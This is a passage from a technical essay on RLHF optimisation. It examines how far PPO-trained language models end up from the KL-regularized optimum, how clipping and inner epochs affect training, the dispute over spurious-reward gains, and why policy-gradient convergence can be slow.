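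Researchers have used the relation mainly to train models. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), for example, estimates Z from samples and then minimizes the squared difference between the log ratio and the reward term. The test would measure the error remaining after such a run. Published results of the test on a finished PPO model are hard to find, and there may be none, even though a team with access to both sets of weights could run it in an afternoon on a few hundred prompts.

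### Calculating the distance from Z

Rearranging the gap identity gives the distance directly:

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

J is computed from the policy's own samples. Its KL term has to be estimated, because computing the exact divergence between two arbitrary language models is hard (*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, 2025). An error of one nat in that estimate shifts the distance by one nat. Errors in the mean reward have a larger effect because the formula divides them by β, so at β = 0.02 an error of 0.1 shifts the distance by 5 nats.

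Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so the obvious way to estimate it is to sample many of those responses and average. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this estimate for tasks such as mathematics, where the reward is 1 or 0 and Z depends only on β and the reference policy's success rate. With β = 0.1 and a success rate of 1%, log Z is 5.40. A trained policy that solves the problem 90% of the time and has a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference has J = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Its distance from the optimum is log Z − J/β = 5.40 − 4.0 = 1.4 nats.

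Moderate errors in the success rate have little effect, since an error of a factor of two changes the distance by at most 0.7 nats. The estimate is unreliable for problems that the reference almost never solves. In 100 attempts at a problem with a 1% success rate, there is a 37% chance of no successes. The estimate of log Z is then 0, and the calculated distance is −4.0 nats, which is impossible because the distance can't be negative.

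Reward-model scores make the same problem much worse, because a few rare responses with very high scores can account for most of Z. If π* is 16 nats from the reference, only about one reference sample in nine million resembles what π* typically produces. A set of samples that misses those responses underestimates Z, which makes the policy look closer to the optimum than it is. In the toy case, fifty samples from the reference miss the third response 61% of the time. When that happens and the other two appear in their usual proportions, the partly trained policy's estimated distance from the optimum is −0.13 nats, while the true distance is 0.161.

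A team can avoid some of this by sampling from the trained policy. The average of exp(R/β) over its responses, where R is the penalized reward, is also an unbiased estimate of Z. Subtracting the average of R/β from the logarithm of that estimate gives a number that is, on average over repeated samples, no larger than the true distance. At β = 0.02, two responses whose penalized rewards differ by 0.2 give 4.3 nats. A large average over many prompts would be good evidence that a policy is far from π*. A small average would be weak evidence that it is close, since the collapsed toy policy gets exactly zero despite being 1.352 nats from π*.

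### Measurements on small models

Measuring the distance requires both an upper and a lower bound on log Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to get both and used it to measure how far PPO ended up from its target.

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many responses in parallel. At each step, the program adds a token to every partial response and weights each one using a learned "twist function", which predicts the exponentiated reward of the finished response. It then copies partial responses with high weights and drops those with low weights. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of Z, even if the twist function is poor. The logarithm of a noisy unbiased estimate is too low on average, so this gives the lower bound on log Z.

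For the upper bound, the program places one exact sample from π* among the partial responses and keeps it through every round of copying. This makes the logarithm of the same product too high on average. The true log Z lies between the two averages, which get closer together as the number of parallel responses grows. For the comparisons with PPO, a simpler version without the intermediate copying gave bounds about as tight, so Zhao and colleagues used it with 500 responses and took the midpoint of the two bounds.

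The experiments used three tasks. In the first, TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens, and the reward was a classifier's log probability that the text was toxic. In the second, GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" for 10 tokens, with a reward for sounding like a one-star review. In the third, an infilling task, the TinyStories model wrote 15 tokens that had to lead into 10 given tokens, and the reward was the log probability of those 10 tokens under the original model.

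In all three tasks, β was 1 in the notation used here. (The paper's β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of this one.) The optimum is therefore exactly the Bayesian posterior described earlier, and it can be sampled exactly. For the first two tasks, this means drawing texts from the original model and accepting each with the probability the classifier gives it. For infilling, the original model generates 25 tokens, and the first 15 are treated as an exact posterior sample given the last 10.

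The table gives the distances in nats, averaged over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for PPO. The last two columns show the lowest value among the six methods compared.

| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | Lowest KL(π‖π*) | Lowest KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.98 (PPO) | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
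| Infilling | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

KL(π‖π*) is large when the policy often gives responses that the optimum gives less often. When β = 1, it equals the difference between the best possible J and the policy's J, which was 0.98 for the PPO policy for toxic stories.

KL(π*‖π) averages over the optimum's responses, and it is large when the policy rarely gives those responses. Huang and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much a policy under-represents the target's behaviour. It doesn't appear in J, so PPO doesn't directly minimize it. It would be infinite if the policy had zero probability of giving even one of the optimum's responses, however small the objective gap was.

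On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL divergence of all the methods in the direction it optimizes, KL(policy‖optimum). Two other methods did better in the opposite direction, KL(optimum‖policy), so PPO missed more of the text the optimum would produce. The gap was larger on infilling, where the best method was distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains on samples from the target. PPO's KL(optimum‖policy) there was 14.07 nats and DPG's was 4.90, so PPO gave the optimum's texts about 9,600 times less probability than DPG did, on a geometric average.

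The comparison also helps separate the shortfall caused by training from the shortfall caused by the network. All the methods used the same type of network to learn a correction to the original model's probabilities. Another method got within 0.55 nats of the optimum on sentiment, so the network could represent a policy at least that close, and around half of PPO's 1.04-nat shortfall must come from training. For infilling, at least 6 of the 19 nats come from training. For toxic stories, no method beat PPO, so its 0.98-nat shortfall could come from either training or the network.

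The distances alone don't show how much of the original gap PPO closed, because that depends on how far the untrained model was from the target. PPO also had far more responses per prompt than almost any RLHF run offers. For toxic stories and sentiment, it trained on about 205,000 responses to a single prompt (2,048 batches of 100), whereas InstructGPT had about eight per prompt. It still ended about a nat from the target. But Zhao and colleagues made four gradient steps on each batch without tuning that number, so a better configuration might have got closer.

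Infilling is more like RLHF in that every set of 10 tokens defines a different target and the policy has to generalize across them. The distance from the optimum was almost 20 times as large for this task. The number of targets doesn't explain all of that increase, because the task itself is also harder. Very few 15-token passages lead naturally into 10 arbitrary tokens, so most samples earn a very low reward.

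These figures are hard to apply to deployed models. A nat spread over 20 tokens is about 0.05 nats per token, and at that rate a 500-token answer would be about 25 nats from the optimum, but nobody knows whether the rate stays the same for longer texts or larger models. At the 1.3 nats per token found for infilling, the same answer would be about 650 nats from the optimum.

The targets were also mild, which matters even more. With β = 1 and a classifier's log probability as the reward, the optimum is just the base model conditioned on the classifier's verdict. Zhao and colleagues also tried sharper targets, with β = 0.1 for toxic stories and β = 0.01 for reviews. But they had no exact samples from these targets, and therefore no upper bound on log Z, so they could only show examples of the text. Those values of β are closer to the ones used in large RLHF runs, so the measurement is missing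 where it would be most useful.

### Work since 2024

Later papers have mostly used the distance to π* as a theoretical tool. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* derives bounds on it to choose comparisons for people to label. Huang and colleagues calculate the divergence between π* and the policy in both directions for a model that has not yet been trained, where the ratio of π* to the policy depends only on the reward, and use the result to select training data. Neither calculation measures how far a PPO-trained policy ends up from π*.

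The closest thing to a new measurement is a toy experiment by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, to continue one prompt with at most two tokens. With so few possible outputs, they could calculate the total probability of outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO cut this probability quickly at first and then barely reduced it further. A method that deliberately sampled bad outputs pushed it much lower, though the two methods' average rewards were nearly identical. The main experiment had no KL penalty, so it doesn't measure the distance to π*, but it clearly shows that a reward curve may not reveal a remaining difference between policies.

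Nobody seems to have published a measurement of KL(π‖π*) for a model of the size that companies deploy, so the evidence for those models is indirect.

### A rough estimate for large models

One indirect approach is to ask how far π* should be from the reference and compare that with how far trained models have moved. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general formula for the optimum's distance from the reference, which in the notation used here is

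KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z

Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) moves it up by s²/β without changing its width, so the optimum's mean reward is m + s²/β. For a Gaussian, log Z is m/β + s²/(2β²). Subtracting leaves

KL(π*‖π_ref) = s²/(2β²)

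With s = 1, this gives:

| β | Rise in mean reward | KL of the optimum from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 nats |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 nats |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 nats |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 nats |

The reported distances are far smaller than the formula gives. Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001 and typically stayed below 100 nats. Their rewards may not have had a standard deviation of 1, but that could hardly explain the gap. For the formula to give 100 nats, the standard deviation s would have to be about 0.014, a difference in reward at which people would choose the better response 50.4% of the time. The 6 and 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' style runs were targets for their adaptive controller, so they don't show how far away the optimum for a fixed β would be.

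The estimate cannot be taken literally. At β = 0.02, it requires that some responses score 50 standard deviations above the mean and that their frequency still follows the Gaussian curve that far out, which no sample from a reference policy could confirm. The distance also seems too large for text. A policy that always gave the same answer y would be −log π_ref(y) nats from the reference, or 1,000 nats for a fluent 500-token answer at an assumed 2 nats per token. The estimate therefore places the optimum further from the reference than a policy that has collapsed onto one ordinary answer.

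The optimum's distance from the reference depends heavily on the tail of the reward distribution. If the rewards are Gaussian but can't exceed 5 standard deviations above the mean, the optimum at β = 0.02 is 16 nats from the reference instead of 1,250, and at β = 0.001 it is 19 nats instead of 500,000. Under that assumption, a run that ended at 50 nats would be further from the reference than the optimum is, so its small KL would not be evidence that it stopped short.

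As β falls, the optimum moves away from the reference at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward under the optimum. The Gaussian formula assumes that this variance never shrinks. If the reward has a maximum, the variance shrinks to almost nothing once most responses score close to it, and the optimum nearly stops moving.

The shape of the reward curve gives some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth. For the Gaussian optima, reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL and never levels off. Bai and colleagues observed roughly this relation during training, but they also explain why almost any path should begin this way. For a small change in the policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, whereas KL grows with its square. The relation therefore doesn't show that their policies were on the path of exact optima. However, the curve would have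 flattened if the policies had been close to a reward ceiling, so the ceiling was probably not what kept these runs below 100 nats.

If reward rises as a√KL, J peaks where KL = a²/(4β²). The gain assumed earlier for Bai's runs, 2 units of reward over 100 nats, gives a = 0.2. At β = 0.001, J would keep rising until 10,000 nats, a hundred times the KL that most of the runs reached. With the same a and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, J would peak at only 25 nats, which even a fairly short run might reach. The case that PPO stopped before reward and penalty balanced is therefore strong for the smallest coefficients and much weaker for the moderate ones. A policy at such a peak could still be far from π*, because when s = 1 the Gaussian optima gain about 1.4 units of reward per square-root nat, seven times the assumed 0.2.

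## What clipping and repeated passes over a batch do

PPO clips probability ratios to keep each update small, so clipping is an obvious possible cause when a policy stops short of π*. It might slow training so much that the budget runs out before the policy reaches π*, or it might change the updates so that training moves toward a different policy.

### Where the gradient is zero

For each token, the clipped surrogate is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, so its form depends on the sign of the advantage A and on the probability ratio ρ. With ε = 0.2 there are six cases:

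| Advantage | Probability ratio | Surrogate | Effect of the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | ρA | Raises its probability |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | ρA | Raises its probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2A | None |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8A | None |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | ρA | Lowers its probability |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | ρA | Lowers its probability |

The gradient of the surrogate is ρA ∇log π where the surrogate equals ρA, and zero where it is constant. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its ratio is above the clipping range and its advantage is positive, or below the range and its advantage is negative.

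A token's ratio can also leave the range in the direction opposite to the one its advantage favors, because all tokens share the network's parameters and an update meant for one token changes the probabilities of others. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has fallen to a ratio of 0.5. The smaller of 0.5A and 0.8A is 0.5A, so the token keeps its gradient and the next step can raise its probability again. Without the minimum, the surrogate would be a constant 0.8A, with no gradient to raise the probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

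In standard PPO, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3 contributes nothing to the update, so clipping doesn't pull the ratio back into the range. Wang and colleagues added such a pull, which they call rollback, to their variant of PPO.

None of the six cases involves π_ref. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, it affects the update only through the advantage A, so clipping limits steps towards the reference in the same way as steps away from it. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, so when clipping removes a token's reward gradient, only the penalty's gradient acts on that token for the rest of the batch.

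### The first step on a fresh batch

Every ratio is 1 at the first step on a new batch, so no token is outside the range and the gradient of the surrogate is

∇L = E[ A ∇log π ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient, and it doesn't depend on ε. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the first step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. Its size depends on the surrogate's slope and the optimizer's settings, and a large enough step can move the policy far outside the clipping range before clipping has any effect.

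Clipping creates no resting point near the reference. If the advantages are exact and a small change to the parameters would still raise J, the gradient at the first step on the next batch is not zero, so the policy moves. At π* all the advantages are zero, so the policy stays there with or without clipping.

This argument is weaker when advantages are estimated from a few responses. Lucky and unlucky samples cancel out in the plain policy gradient, but they may not after clipping removes some of them.

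### How inner epochs make clipping matter

PPO never clips if it takes only one gradient step per batch. Clipping can start at the second step, and it becomes more likely with each further step on the same responses. During the first inner epoch, the ratio of a response PPO hasn't trained on yet changes only because of updates on other responses. From the second inner epoch on, PPO trains again on responses it has already used.

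The partly trained toy policy shows what happens. It gives its three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and their advantages are −0.167, +0.308 and +0.556. Suppose the batch contains the responses in exactly these proportions, and each gradient step changes the three logits, the network's outputs before they become probabilities, with a step size of 1. The ratios develop as follows:

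| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After step 1 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| After step 2 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| After step 3 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| After step 3 without clipping | 0.82 | 1.44 | 1.42 |

After step 2, the ratios of the two good responses are above 1.2, so clipping removes their gradients. Their ratios still rise at step 3 because the first response has a negative advantage and is still inside the range, so the update lowers its probability and leaves more for the other two.

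The policy stops moving only when the first response's ratio falls to 0.8, at a probability of 0.56. The other two responses then have a combined probability of 0.44, up from 0.30, so on average they are 1.47 times as likely as at the start of the batch. Clipping has slowed the policy but has not kept every ratio within 1.2.

### A speed limit of 20% per batch

If clipping did keep every ratio at or below 1.2, raising a token's probability from p to q would take at least log(q/p)/log 1.2 batches, rounded up. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 multiplies the probability by 500, which would take at least 35 batches. Going from 0.000001 to 0.5 multiplies it by 500,000, which would take at least 72 batches.

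These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of batches used to train InstructGPT and Llama 2. Even the rarer token could have become common well before the end of such a run if nearly every batch had pushed its probability up. But InstructGPT had only about eight responses per prompt. If a token matters only for one prompt and those eight responses fall in different batches, updates on them can multiply its probability by at most 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3. Any larger rise has to come from what the policy learns on other prompts.

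The limit is looser still for whole responses, because the ratios of their tokens multiply. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes about 80 million times as likely, a change of 18 nats in a single batch. Few real responses could change this much, since a token that already has a probability above 0.83 can't become 1.2 times as likely. But a response with only a dozen uncertain tokens could still become about 9 times as likely.

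The limit also applies only to tokens in the batch. Suppose the common next word has probability 0.999 and a better one has 0.001. If a batch contains only the common word, with a negative advantage, PPO can lower its probability to 0.8 times the old value, or about 0.8, before clipping sets in. If the better word receives all the rest, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.2, a factor of about 200.

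Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least three possible actions, keeping the sampled action's ratio within the clipping range does not bound the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, because the probability of another action can fall to zero. The figures of 35 and 72 batches are therefore illustrations of scale, and a real run could need fewer batches or many more.

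### Ratios outside the range

In practice, even the sampled actions don't stay within the range. Wang and colleagues trained PPO on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks with ε = 0.2 and found ratios above 4 on almost all tasks. At a factor of 4 per batch, the rise from 0.001 to 0.5 would take 5 batches instead of 35.

Wang and colleagues attribute these violations of the clipping range to the parameters that samples share. When the overall gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient that would push a clipped ratio further out, the next step moves that ratio outwards even though its own term contributes no gradient. Similar samples make this likely, as does momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps. Across a million samples, they found this alignment in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

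Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid and recorded the largest ratio in each training step. It consistently exceeded 1 + ε, both in full PPO and in a version with only the core algorithm, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. A few ratios can therefore be extreme while typical changes are small, so the largest ratio is a poor measure of how fast the whole policy moves.

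The two versions of PPO used the same clipping but behaved differently. In the stripped-down version, the KL divergence per update tended to rise during training, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Engstrom and colleagues attribute much of PPO's behaviour to auxiliary details such as reward scaling and a declining learning rate. Both papers studied agents trained from scratch, which change much faster than a language model does during fine-tuning, so their ratios may not carry over to RLHF.

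### How much clipping happens in RLHF

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, measured clipping in RLHF. They trained Pythia-6.9B on summarization and dialogue, and Llama-7B on dialogue. In all these settings, PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average. They conclude that the policy changed so slowly between batches that training was close to on-policy.

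They then turned off clipping for both the policy and the value model. The reward curves barely changed and, if anything, rose slightly. They attribute this to a pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few tokens at each position, which makes destructively large updates unlikely.

If clipping had been the main thing slowing these runs, removing it should have made the reward rise clearly faster. The learning rate is more likely to be the main limit, because it sets the size of every step, including those that clipping doesn't affect. But it can only be raised so far, since the InstructGPT runs with high learning rates diverged despite clipping. Small steps and a limited number of them explain the slow progress towards π* better than clipping does.

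Ahmadian and colleagues compared rewards, though, and didn't measure the distance to π*. Clipping could reduce average reward only slightly and still keep the policy from giving some responses that π* would give. Even a low clip fraction might matter if PPO mostly clips the rare tokens that would have to become much more common for the policy to reach the optimum.

### Wider ranges in reasoning RL

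Rare tokens became a practical concern with reasoning models, which developers train on long solutions to problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system for Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model. Each rollout batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and the system made 16 gradient updates per batch. Clipping could affect 15 of those updates, far more than in a run with one update per batch.

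In early runs with ordinary clipping, entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and when it collapses, the responses to a prompt become nearly identical. *DAPO* attributes the collapse to the upper clipping limit, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token with probability 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08 and so is not restricted. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the tokens that PPO clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

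The developers raised the upper end of the range to 1.28 but kept the lower end at 0.8, because lowering it would have let the policy push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. At a factor of 1.28 per batch, the rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 26 batches instead of 35. With the wider range, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%. This was a small part of the total improvement from 30% to 50%. The developers added their changes one after another, so the benefit of each may depend on the order.

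These runs had no KL penalty, and so no π* as defined earlier. But they show that clipping can determine which responses gain probability when training makes many updates per batch.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that upper clipping lowers entropy and lower clipping raises it when one token holds nearly all the probability. Only the rare tokens' probability ratios can then easily leave the clipping range. Upper clipping limits how far these tokens' probabilities rise, which keeps the distribution concentrated, while lower clipping limits how far they fall. A freshly initialized network has a near-uniform policy with no dominant token, and its entropy stayed roughly constant when Park and colleagues trained it with random rewards.

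Pretrained models mostly meet the condition. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

The proof covers a simplified policy and optimizer, so Park and colleagues also tested a real update. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for one gradient step, then copied the model and the optimizer's state. From these copies, they took the second step with no clipping, upper clipping only, lower clipping only, or both. Upper clipping alone lowered the average entropy by about 0.0016, and lower clipping alone raised it by about 0.0005. With both thresholds at the usual 0.2, upper clipping had about three times as large an effect as lower clipping, which helps explain why entropy tends to fall under ordinary settings.

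Removing upper clipping raised the share of competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% with ordinary clipping to 58.5%, averaged over three training runs. Its average accuracy per attempt hardly changed, at 38.2% against 38.0%. The spread between runs was around 3 points, so the increase in problems solved is suggestive.

With right-or-wrong rewards, π* keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference. If upper clipping limits how much the rarer correct solutions gain probability, the policy drifts towards a narrower mix than π* has. It is then no longer heading towards π*, and may even be further from the reference than π* is.

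### Random rewards and the dispute over clipping

Random rewards provide a cleaner test. If a coin flip decides the reward, every response has the same expected reward, so the optimum for any positive β is the reference policy. The unclipped policy gradient averages to zero, so any steady drift must come from the algorithm.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue can amplify habits the model learned in pretraining. One such habit, writing code as part of the reasoning without running it, rose in frequency from 65% to over 90%. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often failed to improve.

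The argument resembles *DAPO*'s. Upper clipping lets an already likely token gain more probability than an unlikely one when both happen to be rewarded. In a direct test described in a June 2025 summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the gain appeared with clipping but was no longer reliable when the researchers disabled clipping or kept the policy equal to the one that had generated the responses.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found something similar when they compared GRPO and PPO with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the policy gradient without clipping. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left the same Qwen model's performance unchanged. This supports the view that something in GRPO and PPO produces the drift, but GRPO and PPO also normalize rewards or advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

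Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) posed the main challenge to the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards and hyperparameters taken from Shao and colleagues. The clip fraction never exceeded 0.2%. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, roughly the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts.

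Chen and colleagues also calculate that, for these settings, the unclipped surrogate is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This comparison is less decisive than the experiment because the two quantities add up differently across responses. Under random rewards, the unclipped terms are positive as often as negative and tend to cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of responses. Upper clipping always reduces the surrogate, and a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of responses. If the bias always pushed the policy the same way, one 17 times smaller would match the unclipped sum after about 300 responses, well below the 2,048 in each batch of these runs.

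As an alternative to clipping, Chen and colleagues propose that the gains arise because stronger models lose less when random rewards mislabel their responses. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses would have a combined advantage of 3, before the usual division by the standard deviation. With random rewards, they lose 3 on average, which leaves zero. With 8 correct responses, the combined advantage and the average loss are both 4, which again leaves zero. This explanation therefore predicts that accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise on average.

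Contamination is another possible explanation, since Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore only help the model recall answers it had already seen.

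Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved. But they acknowledge that its base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so it is a weak counterexample. A smaller Qwen model that may also be contaminated didn't make similar gains, which suggests at least that contamination alone isn't enough to produce them.

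Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026. *Checking the Checkers* says the question is open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

There is much more agreement about clipping's effect on entropy. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and that loosening the upper or lower end of the clipping range changed entropy in the predicted direction. The dispute is about whether this effect improves accuracy, but the change in entropy matters for the distance to π* either way.

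Park and colleagues also found the effect with a KL term in the loss. When rewards are random, the reference policy is the optimum, π*, so clipping moves a run that starts from the reference policy away from π*. The size of this error under real rewards is unknown, because an informative reward produces gradients that don't cancel and may easily outweigh this error.

### Training without clipping

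Taking one gradient step per batch is the simplest way to avoid clipping bias. Methods based on REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient algorithm, do this without a probability ratio. Ahmadian and colleagues applied REINFORCE to whole responses, multiplying ∇log π(y|x) by each response's penalized reward minus a baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. The average of these updates is exactly the gradient of J, so they aren't systematically biased toward tokens that were already likely.

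Even with an unbiased gradient, the learning rate and the training budget still limit progress, and taking only one step per batch can be less efficient. With one pass over each batch instead of four, Stiennon and colleagues would have needed four times as many responses to take the same number of gradient steps. *DAPO* made its 16 updates per batch in one pass, so an on-policy version could use the same total number of responses, but it would have to stop and generate new ones after every 512 instead of every 8,192.

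Removing clipping while keeping several updates per batch is riskier. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply. Ahmadian and colleagues saw no such failure in RLHF, where the responses were short and the policy changed little between batches. Clipping seems to matter most as protection against occasional large updates. Runs that don't need this protection are usually ones in which clipping had little effect on the path of training.

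## Weak gradients and responses that are never sampled

Training can stall far from π* even without clipping or a stopping rule. The gradient of J depends on how often the policy already produces the responses whose probabilities need to change. If it rarely produces them, the gradient can be close to zero even when most of the possible improvement remains.

### Two possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the better one earns Δ more reward than the other. Let p be the policy's probability of the better response, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, and ℓ₀ the log-odds under the reference policy. Apart from a constant,

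J = pΔ − β KL(π‖π_ref)

As p rises, the KL divergence changes at the rate ℓ − ℓ₀, and as ℓ rises, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of J is therefore

dJ/dℓ = p(1 − p) [ Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ₀) ]

The policy has one logit per response, and ℓ is the difference between the two. Gradient ascent raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so ℓ moves at twice this rate:

dℓ/dt = 2p(1 − p) [ Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ₀) ]

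Here t is the step size times the number of steps, and the steps are small. The bracket is zero only at ℓ = ℓ₀ + Δ/β, which is the KL-regularized optimum. With exact gradients, the policy always moves towards this optimum and can stop only there.

Its speed depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. For the same value of the bracket, progress at p = 0.001 is about 250 times slower. The table gives the time the better response needs to reach a probability of 50%, with Δ = 1 and no penalty:

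| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 |

The first doubling, from 0.001 to 0.002, takes half of the 506 units of time. The total time grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, while the minimum time imposed by clipping grows only with log(1/p), so for rare enough responses the weak gradient limits progress more than clipping does.

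The equation also shows why a small β makes the optimum hard to reach. Write D for the distance still to go in log-odds, ℓ₀ + Δ/β − ℓ. The bracket equals βD, so

dD/dt = −2βp(1 − p) D

Even at p = 0.5, the policy covers only a fraction β/2 of the remaining distance per unit of time, or 1% at β = 0.02. Lowering β moves the optimum further away, but the policy starts out at the same speed, 2p(1 − p)Δ. (The natural policy gradient would remove the factor p(1 − p).)

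With more than two responses, a weak gradient can also move the policy in a poor direction at first. The gradient for each response's logit is its probability times its advantage. In the toy case, the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their initial advantages are −0.11, 0.89 and 1.89, so their gradients are −0.099, 0.080 and 0.019. The best response has about twice the advantage of the second-best, but its logit rises only about a quarter as fast. After nine exact steps of size 1, the second-best response has a probability of about 0.32, close to its optimal probability. The best response has reached only 0.022, far below its optimal probability of 0.259. Later steps close this gap, but a run that ended here would produce a policy much like the off-course one.

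### Convergence rates in theory

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, again with three actions and exact gradients but no penalty. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved to the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

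They also proved general rates for tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every action. Without a penalty, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this guarantee is uninformative for the first 10,000 steps. The 1/t rate can't be improved, because after enough steps the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is now the difference in reward between the two best actions.

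An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential rather than 1/t. The KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus β log π_ref added to the reward, so a tabular policy trained on J should also converge exponentially, with different constants. But the rate depends on the smallest probability of any response, including the bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had roughly 10¹¹³ possible responses, so the smallest probability is at most 10⁻¹¹³ and the guarantee has no practical value.

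Convergence can be even slower when a policy makes decisions in sequence. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed that the number of steps needed to converge can grow at least exponentially with the effective horizon, which is roughly how many decisions ahead rewards still count. This holds even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy.

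These results are worst cases for tabular policies, in which learning about one response reveals nothing about the others. A language model's parameters affect all its responses, so it can learn a general habit, such as answering the question, from many prompts at once. This is presumably why RLHF gets visible results in a few hundred batches. The theory therefore doesn't predict how long a real run takes, but it does show that gradient ascent on J can be slow even though J has only one maximizer.

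### Prompts with little variation in reward

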